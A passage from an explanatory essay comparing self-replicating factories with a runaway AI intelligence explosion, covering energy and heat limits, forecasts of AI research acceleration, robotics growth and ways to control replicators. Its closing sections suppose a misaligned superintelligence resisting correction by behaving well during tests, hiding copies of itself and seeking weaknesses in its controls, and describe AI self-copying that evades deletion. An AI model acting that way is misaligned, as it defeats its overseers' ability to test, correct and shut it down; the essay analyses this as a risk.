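Machines that copy themselves faster reach the heat limit after fewer doublings because they use the same construction energy in less time. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, 1,200 TW is enough to build about 380 billion tonnes of machinery a year. A 100-tonne seed that doubled every year would need 1,200 TW during its 32nd or 33rd doubling, about when it ran short of carbon from the air. If it doubled every four months, it would reach the heat limit one or two doublings earlier.

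Freitas found the same trade-off for ecophagy, the consumption of the biosphere by microscopic machines. He calculated that the last doubling would have to take about 20 months to avoid warming the Earth by more than about 4°C. Faster machines would produce more heat and be easier to detect. However, he applied the 100 megajoules to every kilogram of living matter, although less than a quarter of it would become machinery and only half of that machinery would be built in the last doubling. Counting only the machinery built in that doubling reduces the minimum time set by heat from 20 months to little more than two.

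*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) defines the "Kelvin Limit" as the point at which waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 100°C. It reports that growth of 15 per cent a year, the recent rate for AI's electricity use, would reach this limit in 67 years. But these figures fit a calculation that starts from all human energy use, not from the small part that AI uses. If only AI's electricity use grew at that rate, reaching the limit would take more than a century. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post on the paper, makes the more important point that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before its surface reached 100°C.

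*Explosive growth from AI automation* calls it "very unlikely" that fundamental physical limits would prevent explosive economic growth this century. This is consistent with the figures above, because six doublings would make energy use about 60 times larger and would take 16 years at 30 per cent a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth. The economy could also keep growing in value by using energy more efficiently. But at one doubling a year, physical expansion on Earth could last only about a decade.

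### Moving into space

Machines in orbit can radiate their heat into space without warming the Earth, and they displace no living things. The asteroid belt contains enough matter for 21 doublings of everything people have made, and the Moon enough for 26. But if orbiting panels sent their power to the ground, it would add heat there, just as power from a reactor does.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes the best-known scheme for industry on this scale. The paper argues that a civilisation could launch probes to other galaxies, which would take a very large amount of power. To supply it, the paper proposes taking Mercury apart and turning it into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

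The work would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Automated equipment would use the power to mine rock and throw it into space, where other machines would make it into collectors. These would beam power back to Mercury to speed up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- a third of the sunlight reaching the collectors becomes usable power on Mercury;
- a tenth of that power goes into launching material, and the rest into processing it or into losses;
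- half the material is suitable for collectors;
- processing the material and putting the collectors into orbit takes five years.

"Eternity in six hours" estimates that dismantling Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors would take 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four. In each five-year cycle, one square kilometre of collectors gathers enough energy to launch the material for nearly 700 more. Growing from the first square kilometre to the full swarm takes about 55 doublings, so each takes less than seven months on average, rather than five years. The mines, launchers and factories would also have to multiply about 700-fold in each cycle, and the calculation does not include the energy or time needed to build them.

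Heat is a more definite problem. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a critique of the scheme by thequantummilkman, points out that Mercury would have to radiate away whatever power the launchers wasted. If the Sun's whole output arrived there as heat, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvins, far above the melting point of any material. The planet would become too hot for the machinery about two decades into the project. Removing the whole planet would take more than 800 years if half the power became heat and the surface had to stay below 2,000 kelvins, roughly where its rocks melt.

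Thinner collectors would largely solve this problem. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm uses about 4 kilograms of material per square metre. If the collectors were a hundred times lighter, the swarm would need 1 per cent of Mercury's mass, and the machines could lift that much in about 14 years at 2,000 kelvins. thequantummilkman also suggests moving on to asteroids once Mercury gets too hot, because many small bodies lose heat more easily than one large one.

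A complete swarm would capture the Sun's entire output, 44 doublings above present human energy use. To keep growing, the machines would have to travel to other stars, and the speed of light would then prevent exponential growth. In t years, machines leaving the Sun can travel at most t light years, so the volume they can reach, and roughly the number of stars in it, is proportional to t³.

Under cubic growth, each doubling takes longer than the last. The number of stars within reach doubles each time the expansion time increases by 26 per cent. After 100 years of expansion, the next doubling takes 26 years, and after 1,000 years it takes 260. Growth slows further once the sphere is wider than the thickness of the Milky Way's disc, because the number of stars within reach then increases roughly with the square of the expansion time. Growth also slows for a colony on the ground if it can expand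 only at its edge, but on Earth ships could carry seeds to new sites.

The expansion of the universe sets an outer limit. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes leaving at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion galaxies, and that the rest are moving out of reach. Growing from one galaxy to 4 billion takes only 32 doublings, but the distances are so large that these doublings would take billions of years.

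### Why an intelligence explosion has different limits

Software can improve without more land, materials or power. If a better algorithm does the same work with half the computation, existing chips can do twice as much. Factories have no equally large source of improvement, because a steel shaft of a given size always needs the same amount of steel. Lighter designs can help, as they do for solar panels, but only until the parts become too weak or thin to work.

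Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates how far AI could progress before reaching physical limits. It measures progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency. The last column converts the paper's estimates into doublings.

| Source of improvement | Possible increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹² | 40 |
| Chip technology | 10⁶ | 20 |
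| Number of chips, using energy available on Earth | 10⁵ | 17 |
| Number of chips, using all the Sun's energy | a further 10⁹ | a further 30 |

The software estimate is very uncertain. Forethought assumes that training the first AI to match top human experts will take 100,000 times as much computation as a person uses to learn, so matching human efficiency would account for five of the twelve factors of ten. The other seven depend on how far software can surpass the brain, which nobody has measured. The estimate for chip technology is easier to check against physics, because it relies on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

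Doublings of compute also improve AI less than one might expect. Forethought equates the whole software increase with about four improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. Forty doublings of factories, by contrast, would produce about a trillion times as many goods, if there were room for the factories and their output. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that even a perfect reasoner would not be all-knowing or all-powerful, and that progress might stall much earlier because of weaknesses in the AI that started it.

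Forethought estimates that the main delay in improving software is the time needed to train a new model, about three months, while new chip factories take years to build. A software explosion could therefore go through many rounds of improvement before the first additional chip factory opened.

Once software stops improving, AI faces the same limits as any other industry. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that AI used 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, or about 0.05 TW. If the number of chips grew by Forethought's factor of 100,000 and each chip used the same power, AI would need about 5,000 TW. Supplying that much power would require solar panels on most of the world's land, or other power sources that added four times as much heat as the 1 per cent mark.

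## Could factories run away without superintelligence?

People or machines must design a self-copying factory and keep it running, and they may also improve it. Engineers can design it once, in an ordinary office. But every factory has to be run and repaired every day, so the capacity to do this work must grow with the number of factories.

### Design, repair and improvement

Human intelligence is enough to design a self-replicating factory, provided that a workable design exists and is not too complicated for people to find. Engineers can spend decades on the design, build prototypes that fail and consult specialists in any field. Evolution produced algae, which copy themselves, without any intelligence, but it took billions of years and an enormous number of failures.

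Moore expected ordinary automatic control and a fixed blueprint to run his machine. Algae copy themselves without a mind, which is evidence that he could be right. Many algal cells die before dividing, but the population still grows. Similarly, if each factory attempted one copy a year and half the copies never worked, the number of factories would still double every 1.7 years.

Repair is a bigger problem for factories than for algae. An algal cell takes in identical molecules and rebuilds its own parts chemically, while a factory has to cope with varying ore, worn tools, storms and blocked pipes. Suppose a factory has 100,000 components and each fails once in ten years on average. It needs 10,000 repairs a year, or about 27 a day. If fixed routines handle 99 per cent of them and each of the remaining 100 takes a technician one day, one technician can look after about two factories. A million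 factories would need about 450,000 technicians.

If the routines handled 99.99 per cent of failures, 4,500 technicians would be enough. These numbers are only illustrative. Technicians are an external input, so a shortage of them would eventually limit growth, though better control systems would delay it. A control system as capable as a good technician would remove the limit. That is a high standard for a machine, but well below superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive work.

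Improvement matters only if growth is to keep speeding up, and human engineers could revise the design from time to time.

### Is human-level AI enough?

Binder thinks factories could run away without superintelligence or new science. He assumes only AGI, meaning AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost. He expects such AI to be able to control robots because some remote jobs, such as animation and mechanical engineering, already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. An AI that could do every remote job would have those skills and would need only a machine to control.

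He does not think hardware is the obstacle. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated by remote control. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. These examples show that a simple machine can do skilled work under good control. They are weaker evidence about speed, because remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present.

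Much of the argument also depends on the word "every". An AI could do most office work and most AI research but still be clumsy at manual work. Binder answers that people can fill the gaps. If humans still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. That works for a national economy with millions of workers to reassign, but a self-contained factory that needed people for even one task would lack closure from the start.

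Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought expect the industrial explosion to begin after the intelligence explosion. They think AI will automate cognitive work first because AI research covers a narrower range of tasks, leaves plenty of written records to learn from and happens entirely on computers. Data about physical work, by contrast, is expensive to collect.

They also expect the industrial explosion to be slower at first, for two reasons. First, AI technology is improving faster than robotics. The efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, while they guess that robot technology doubles every one to four years. Second, each round of growth is slower because building a complex factory takes longer than training an AI system.

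Production could rise before robots are ready. In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, manual workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems advise them continuously. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could double output per worker, that better-run firms could triple output, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again, for a total of about tenfold. That seems high, since the extra workers would need extra machines. Whatever its size, the gain is a one-time increase rather than runaway growth, because AI can't increase the number of people available to work.

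Others think superintelligence would make today's factory methods irrelevant. One reader of Forethought's note proposed starting with a thousand engineered insects of one milligram each. If their number doubled every two days, they would weigh a billion tonnes after 100 days, enough to merge into 10 billion robots of 100 kilograms each.

Davidson doubted that millions of insects could combine into one large machine. Another reader objected that designing the insects would take superintelligence. Food would also be a problem, because the last doubling would use up several weeks of the world's cereal harvest in two days. The proposal is a reason to doubt that factories would remain the best way to grow once superintelligence existed, but it is little evidence about whether factories need superintelligence.

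### Where factories join the intelligence explosion

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought describe three feedback loops that could speed up AI progress. The last column gives their rough odds that each loop alone would make progress accelerate.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Develops better algorithms and training data | About three months to train a new model | 50% |
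| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways of making them | Many months to produce enough new chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Directs robots that build and run more chip plants | Years to build a plant | 80% |

They expect AI to automate the software research loop first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip research relies on physical experiments and on specialists who pass their knowledge from master to apprentice. Chip production involves almost every kind of physical work, including mining.

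The slowest loop is the most likely to run away because it depends least on discovery. If materials last, doubling the number of robots can double how many new ones they build, but software efficiency may not double when research does.

Self-replicating factories would join the chip production loop only if they made chips or something chip plants were short of, such as electricity. Ellery's lunar factory, which would use vacuum tubes, could multiply for decades without making AI any better. A closed factory that relied on modern AI for its repairs would be part of the loop from the start, because it would have to copy a chip plant to copy itself.

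Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider three scenarios fairly plausible. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months and then helps shorten the delays in building chips and factories. In the bumpy one, software improves about a thousandfold, then stalls until hardware catches up. In the gradual one, research on software and chips isn't enough to accelerate AI progress. Progress speeds up only as robots build more chip plants, so significantly superhuman AI arrives after a long industrial expansion.

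The gradual scenario is the closest this literature comes to factories taking off first. In March 2025, the three researchers published an estimate of about 75 per cent that software and chip research together would accelerate progress, leaving about 25 per cent that they would not. Evidence since then has mostly supported the faster scenarios.

### Research is ahead of the robots

Factories could run away before superintelligence only if AI and robots automated physical work before AI transformed research. In late 2026, AI is transforming research first.

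The best evidence on research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

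The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times if the comparison includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling the overall pace of progress implies a much larger speedup in researchers' labour. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms. If only the algorithms are advancing faster, they must advance two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure,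 or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so she estimates a speedup of about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of 12.

Factory design would not speed up as much as AI research. An AI researcher can test many ideas in a day on existing computers, but fully testing a factory requires waiting for it to copy itself.

Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. The share was under 1 per cent in February, and even in August Claude did none of the work with full autonomy, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*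 (IT之家, 2026). Claude models also did the grading, so the trend is more informative than the exact percentage.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expect that some time in 2027 an AI company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human team and no AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the speed-up they now infer. METR's report was their biggest single reason for the change, so their forecast shares the report's uncertainties.

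Robotics is growing quickly too, from a much lower base. Estimates of how many humanoid robots companies shipped in the first half of 2026 differ. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists counts of 19,100 and 22,000 worldwide and over 30,000 for China alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put China's figure above 40,000. Counterpoint Research, which counted 22,000, reported that shipments had nearly quadrupled in a year. If shipments kept quadrupling from about 50,000 in 2026, they would reach 50 million in 2031.

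But few of these machines do anything like the work of a self-copying factory. Counterpoint's total for 2026 had passed 38,000 by the end of September. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* attributes most of the recent growth to theme parks, shops and public venues. Some manufacturers have put humanoids on trial production lines, and at a Beijing trade fair in August robots sorted smartphones on a conveyor belt. Binder mentions robots that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but rebuilding a worn gearbox or relining a furnace is much harder.

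Humanoids are an imperfect measure, though. A factory designed around fixed machines and a few standard parts could use much less capable robots than a home or an ordinary building site would need. Engineers might automate that narrow set of jobs long before robots could do manual work in general. This is the best argument for factories coming first, but it depends on someone designing such a factory.

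### Could human engineers reach closure?

Nobody knows how hard that design would be. Epoch AI complains that forecasters neglect such questions and focus on how capable AI might become. Its researchers find it plausible that automated AI research would soon produce AI that surpasses human experts. They are less sure that superhuman AI would then build molecular machines or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. They point out that a nuclear weapon is probably much harder to develop than an axe, no matter who does the work.

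As a remedy, Epoch AI proposes that researchers define one technology precisely, state their assumptions about AI, including the number of AI workers and the machines they can operate, and then estimate the time or resources needed. For a self-replicating factory, they might specify a 100-tonne plant that digs ordinary ground, assume a million AI engineers of human ability, and estimate when the plant would finish its first copy. Repeating the estimate with human engineers alone would show how much AI contributed.

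The parts analysis that the NASA team skipped would take tens of thousands of hours of work. As a rough estimate, a thousand AI engineers working at human speed could finish it in two days. If the design then needed ten successive prototypes, and each took a year to build a copy of itself, testing would take ten years however clever the engineers were. Better simulations could reduce the number of prototypes, and this is where superintelligence might help most.

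Epoch AI answers the objection that such studies never predict anything with two examples. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first left the atmosphere, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful predictions. Tsiolkovsky's problem was also easier in one respect, because he could check whether the idea could work with a single equation, whereas a closed factory depends on thousands of processes.

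A second objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI suggests modelling a billion AI systems that are each as good as a top human expert. If they could build something within a few years, smarter systems could too. Likewise, if a study showed that ordinary engineers could reach closure in 20 years, it would establish that the design needs no advanced AI. But engineers now routinely work with AI, so a purely human attempt is becoming unlikely.

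### Who would pay for it?

Binder expects heavy investment in robots and automated factories once AGI exists. An automated factory would cost little more than an ordinary one and need no workers. Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. He thinks regulation would slow the build-out but not stop it, because any country that allowed it would soon be far richer than those that did not.

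Making robots is already a business. AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, had revenue of almost 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Its rival Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan in nine months.

This is good evidence that investors would pay for an industrial explosion, but not that they would pay for closure. In *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide*, Stanciuc (2026) attributes China's 97 per cent share of shipments to cheap hardware, heavy state backing and a deep supply chain. Robot makers do well because they can buy parts from many specialised suppliers, and a company that tried to do without those suppliers would probably fall years behind its competitors.

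The most likely customer is therefore a space agency, a country under embargo, or an automated economy that is outgrowing its suppliers. In the last case, the industrial explosion would come before the self-contained factory.

### How factories could still come first

Factories may not need superintelligence to run away, but superintelligence may arrive first. In Binder's model of the transition, if AGI arrived at the end of 2027, electricity output would first double around the end of 2031. By then, AI companies would have had four years to improve their software in rounds of a few months. Binder expects his assumption of unchanging technology to fail within a few doublings, when AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones.

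Self-replicating factories would come before superintelligence only if AI became good enough to run them and then improved very slowly or not at all for years. This could happen if software research had steeply diminishing returns, as in Forethought's gradual scenario.

AI could also stop improving because of a deliberate pause. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause in frontier AI development, followed by an international agreement. If an agreement restricted the training of new models but left existing ones in use, engineers could keep fitting those models into robots, mines and machine shops. Industry could then grow for many years with AI no better than it was when the pause began. How far that growth could go without people would depend on whether those models could handle the last 1 per cent of repairs.

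## How do the dangers differ from those of a runaway superintelligence?

Self-replicating factories and a runaway superintelligence could both escape human control by copying themselves. A factory has to build each copy from tonnes of material, which takes months or years, while an AI system can copy itself as a file. A factory also has no aims of its own, so the danger depends much more on who owns it and what limits its designers set.

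### The grey goo debate

The best-known fear about self-replicating machines is about microscopic ones. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined a replicator that floats in a bottle of chemicals and copies itself every thousand seconds. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion replicators, and within two days they would outweigh the Earth if the chemicals didn't run out first. He also warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to live on natural materials could spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days. He called this danger "grey goo".

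Eighteen years later, in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) said he wished he had picked a less catchy name. He had described the worst case because he feared that people excited by the benefits of nanotechnology would ignore the risks. Instead, swarms of tiny robots came to dominate the public's idea of nanotechnology, and researchers in unrelated fields tried to escape the association by denying that such machines were possible.

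Drexler also had a technical reason for playing down the scenario. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that useful manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. A desktop factory could hold its tiny machines in fixed positions and pass parts between them on conveyors, while its owner supplied purified chemicals, power and instructions. It could make parts for a second factory, so production could still grow exponentially, but it could not move about, feed on natural materials or mutate. A free-living replicator would have to carry equipment to find and digest food, which would make it harder to design and worse at making products, so Phoenix and Drexler concluded that nobody would have a commercial reason to build one.

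This conclusion is only partly reassuring about large factories. Moore's artificial plant would have moved about and fed on natural materials, and any factory without external inputs must also feed on natural materials. The commercial argument holds wherever buying parts is cheaper than making them, so it is weaker on the Moon or under an embargo. It also doesn't apply to someone who wants a runaway replicator as a weapon, although Phoenix and Drexler thought other weapons would be easier to build and more likely to get funding.

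*Self-replicating machines and risk*, published by Drexler's own organisation, the Foresight Institute, argues that replication is the wrong thing to worry about. It compares two desktop factories. The first turns acetylene into tiny standard blocks and assembles them into products. The second buys the blocks and only assembles them. The second does perhaps a tenth of the work and could easily copy itself, since it could be made entirely of blocks. The first would need about 100 times as much machinery to copy itself. Yet a hostile government would gain far more from capturing the first factory, because it can make the second, while neither factory can make the first.

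The example shows that a machine can be dangerous without copying itself, as a modern chip plant might be if misused. But both machines stop working when deliveries stop. Once a machine gathers its own materials, its ability to copy itself determines how far an accident can spread.

### Finding the copies and stopping them

A factory as large as NASA's lunar design, 120 metres across, would be easy to see in satellite images. It would also need panels, pits or intake pipes, and would give off heat. If each factory took a year to copy itself, one runaway factory would become 1,024 in ten years and more than a million in twenty.

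To keep the number of factories at 1,024, demolition crews or bombers would have to destroy about three a day. Keeping it at a million would mean destroying nearly 3,000 a day, so an early response matters more than a powerful one. A single factory that escaped the first attack would take another ten years to grow back to 1,024, which gives searchers plenty of time to find it.

Smaller or faster machines would leave less time to respond. Carl Feynman's Autofac would fit in a garden shed, though someone would have to keep delivering its supplies. Factories on the seabed would also be harder to find.

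The greater difficulty is political. Factories are large and immobile, so they are easy to stop after an accident, but stopping them is much harder if a government wants them to multiply. Bombing a factory in another country is an act of war, and a factory that can make drones can probably make air defences too.

Software is harder to find than a factory. An AI system with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A 10-gigabit connection can transmit that in under 15 minutes, and the copy looks like any other large file. To remove the system, defenders would have to delete every copy, including inactive backups.

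A copied AI still needs chips to run. A large model requires expensive hardware and a lot of electricity, and the owner of the hardware may notice. An escaped AI could therefore copy itself widely in a day but run only on as many computers as it could rent or steal. Data centres are the visible part of an AI-led runaway, and they are as easy to bomb as factories.

### Copying errors

Moore wanted every machine to copy itself from the same blueprints. He wrote that biologists did not yet understand evolution well enough for engineers to imitate it, and that the ability to mutate would be "a doubtful benefit" because the machines might acquire undesirable characteristics.

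Natural selection explains why he was right to worry. Suppose each factory spends half its capacity on goods for its owner and builds a copy of itself every two years. A fault makes one factory in a thousand stop producing goods and copy itself every year instead. After 20 years the faulty factories will be about as numerous as the normal ones, and will then outnumber them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the factories that copy themselves fastest become the most common.

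Factories can avoid most mutations more easily than living things can, because computers can copy a digital blueprint exactly and check the result. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) recommends error-correcting codes for this. The Foresight Guidelines, a voluntary code for nanotechnology from 1999–2000, go further. According to Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft them, a replicator should encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error makes all of it meaningless. A cell usually survives a one-letter change in its DNA and may pass the change on. With an encrypted blueprint, a single changed bit would leave a factory unable to build anything, including copies of itself.

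Encryption would also make a replicator harder to hijack. Dyson found this the most interesting idea in the guidelines, and wondered whether cells had evolved a similar defense against viruses, which take over a cell's machinery to copy themselves. He thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious", but expected people could relax them with experience.

Merkle had proposed another precaution in 1989, which was to prevent replicators from exchanging genetic information, as organisms do through sex. Even bacteria exchange DNA, and Freitas and Merkle quote his view that this exchange is critical to bacteria's ability to evolve. The equivalent rule for factories would be that none may accept design changes from another.

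These measures protect the blueprint but not the machines. A worn lathe cuts slightly inaccurate parts for the next lathe, which may then cut worse ones, even if the blueprint is perfect. The factory would have to keep checking its tools against accurate gauges. This drift is much more likely to stop a factory than to make it spread faster.

Exact copying also gives up the faster growth that new designs could bring, unless engineers test and approve each one. An intelligence explosion, by contrast, depends on change. Each AI system is more capable than the last, so people have to judge the aims of systems they understand less and less. Comparing a file with the original would reveal these changes but not whether they are safe.

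### Harvests, vitamins and broadcasts

Moore's main method of control was harvesting. He suggested giving the machines a tendency to migrate, like lemmings, to assigned places where their owners could collect them. One of his article's illustrations shows a school of them swimming into the mouth of a harvesting factory. He also wanted international controls to decide which areas the machines could use for growth and harvesting. These decisions would affect national rights and nature conservation, and he expected ecologists to object that the machines competed with plants for sunlight.

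Harvesting controls the population only if it keeps pace with growth. Owners would have to collect half the machines every doubling time, and a machine with a faulty migration program would never arrive for collection. Limits on area are easier to check, since satellite images can show whether factories have crossed a boundary, but they work only if governments enforce them.

Another approach is to make the replicator depend on something that nature doesn't provide. Freitas and Merkle call this the "vitamin architecture". Ellery's lunar factory, for example, would import sodium and chlorine, and he has also considered restricting its supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium.

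The best vitamin (an input the factories must get from outside) for controlling them depends on where they are. Sodium and chlorine would give no control over a factory beside the sea, because seawater is full of both. Chips would work much better. But a vitamin also slows growth when the factories outgrow the supply, which gives their owners a reason to design it out. The owners could also get around the control by stockpiling the vitamin or buying it from a rival supplier.

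In the "broadcast architecture", the machines carry no blueprint and follow instructions from a central transmitter. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a cell, whose nucleus sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build proteins. Broadcasting makes each machine smaller and simpler and lets the operator switch them all to a new product at once. The machines stop copying themselves if the broadcasts stop. But anyone who captured the transmitter or imitated its signals would control every machine.

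Designers can combine these methods. Freitas and Merkle describe a scheme in which tiny robot arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, doubling in number until the surfaces are full. The parts, electricity and control signals all come from outside, so the arms could not multiply anywhere else.

Other controls are internal. The Foresight Guidelines suggest programming machines with a termination date. Ellery proposes limiting the number of generations with a counter, which he explained in Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*. Each machine's memory would end in a tail of blank cells. The copying device would always skip the first cell it landed on, so each copy would be one cell shorter than the original. Once the tail was gone, further copying would cut into the instructions.

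Such a tail limits the number of generations, but not necessarily the number of factories. Suppose a factory with a ten-cell tail makes one copy a year. If parent and copy both lose a cell each time, growth stops at 1,024 factories. If only the copy loses one, parents can keep making copies, and there will be more than 600,000 factories after 20 years.

Human cells have a similar counter. Caps on the ends of their DNA, called telomeres, shorten with every division, and most cells stop dividing after about 50 divisions. Cancers escape this limit by producing an enzyme that rebuilds the caps. Ellery concludes that counters in machines could fail in the same way, since a single factory with a broken counter would keep doubling after the others had stopped. If a counter failed in one copy in a million, three counters would all fail in only one copy in a billion billion, as long as they failed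 independently, with no single fault able to disable all three.

Full self-sufficiency removes the controls that depend on outside supply. A factory with complete closure needs no vitamins, and if it also runs itself, it needs no broadcasts. Ellery makes the same point about interstellar probes, which would be too far away for anyone to cut off their supplies. That leaves internal safeguards and physical force. The Foresight Guidelines would prohibit such a factory, because they require that artificial replicators be unable to copy themselves in a natural environment. Freitas and Merkle want laws to prohibit any replicator that is not "inherently safe", meaning unable to evolve or to compete with living things for resources.

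A compromise would be to make the factory self-sufficient in materials but not in information. Each new copy could require a secret digital key from the owner before it started work. This would not slow growth, because keys, unlike chips, weigh nothing, and an owner could issue a million as easily as one. It would protect against accidents, though a thief with enough skill could remove the key requirement.

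Freitas and Merkle are optimistic that replicators can be controlled because people already live with them. Farms depend on crops and animals that reproduce, and drug companies have used engineered bacteria to make human insulin since 1982. But farm animals are easy to control partly because they need feed and fences. Rabbits, which needed neither, overran much of Australia within decades of their release in 1859.

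### Weapons and citizens

Drexler thought the chief danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technology in a competitive world, not what machines might do by accident. Binder reaches a similar view about automated industry. He argues that military power depends on industrial capacity, and that an automated economy could outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon, from artillery shells to drones. It would need no workers to make the weapons and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. A small country with such an economy could therefore have much more firepower than a populous country without one.

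Timing would matter a great deal. If a country starts L years before an equal rival and both economies double every T years, its output is larger by a factor of

2^(L/T)

If production doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, which is Binder's figure. If it doubles every four months, the same lead means 64 times the production. But in Binder's model of the transition, electricity output takes about four years to double for the first time, so a two-year lead would initially give only about 1.4 times the output.

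The follower could also catch up by buying robots or stealing designs. If the leader ran out of land or reached a limit on waste heat, the follower might catch up a few years later. The prospect of losing its lead could tempt the leader to use its advantage while it lasted. Nuclear weapons might still deter an attack, since four times as many drones would not protect a country from a rival's surviving missiles.

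Self-contained factories would make these problems worse in one respect. Governments now restrict weapons programmes partly by blocking exports of special equipment and tracking who buys it. A country whose factories needed no imports could ignore an embargo, and inspectors would have fewer purchases to trace.

Binder also worries about what governments would do to their own people. Rulers have needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and he thinks this need has helped keep governments accountable. Engines replaced horses in farming and war, and Leontief expected something similar to happen to human workers. Rulers who live on oil revenue depend much less on their people, and many neglect them. Binder fears that full automation could put every government in that position.

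Oil wealth does not always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on taxing work. But Norway still needs its citizens for most other things, so it is weak evidence of how institutions would fare in a country that did not. People would also keep some bargaining power for a while, since Binder expects that factories might employ more humans during the early boom. The best time to secure a share of the new wealth would be before that period ended.

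Binder says none of this is inevitable. The machines that make drones can also make houses and hospitals. He estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which an automated economy could reach within about a decade. That would be enough for everyone, but the owners might not share it.

Preventing the build-out would be hard. If one American state banned the robots, he argues, the factories would move to a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology.

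An intelligence explosion might concentrate power even more. Forethought expects that rapid progress in software alone would favour whoever already had the most AI chips and the best algorithms, possibly a single company. An expansion that also needed mines, power stations and construction would spread power across many firms and countries, though it might favour authoritarian states, which can often build faster. Self-contained factories would spread power less, because their owners would not need suppliers.

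### Aims and mistakes

A factory does not try to achieve anything. It keeps copying itself unless its software limits it to, say, a thousand copies. It hides its behaviour from inspectors only if somebody has designed it to. The harm therefore comes from owners with bad intentions or from limits designers got wrong.

Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" describes the second kind of failure. People set up a network of automatic factories for a war, and after it ends they have no way to tell the machines to hand back control. The factories follow their designers' instructions exactly, but those instructions confine each factory to its own area without limiting the network as a whole, so the network keeps using up resources.

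A misaligned superintelligence, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, would be more dangerous because it would have a reason to resist correction. It could not achieve its aims if people changed them or switched it off. It might therefore behave well during tests, hide copies of itself and look for weaknesses in its controls. A termination date or a secret key works on a machine that simply follows its program, but is much less reliable against a system that can work out how to remove it.

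The distinction becomes less clear if factories need capable AI to do their repairs. Such an AI could have the wrong aims without being superintelligent. Copying its software exactly prevents new faults, but a million factories running identical copies would all share any flaw in the original.

Human owners can also deceive others and hide their factories. But people have limited abilities and usually want to survive, so other people can bargain with them or deter them. Nobody knows whether bargaining or deterrence would work on a superintelligence.

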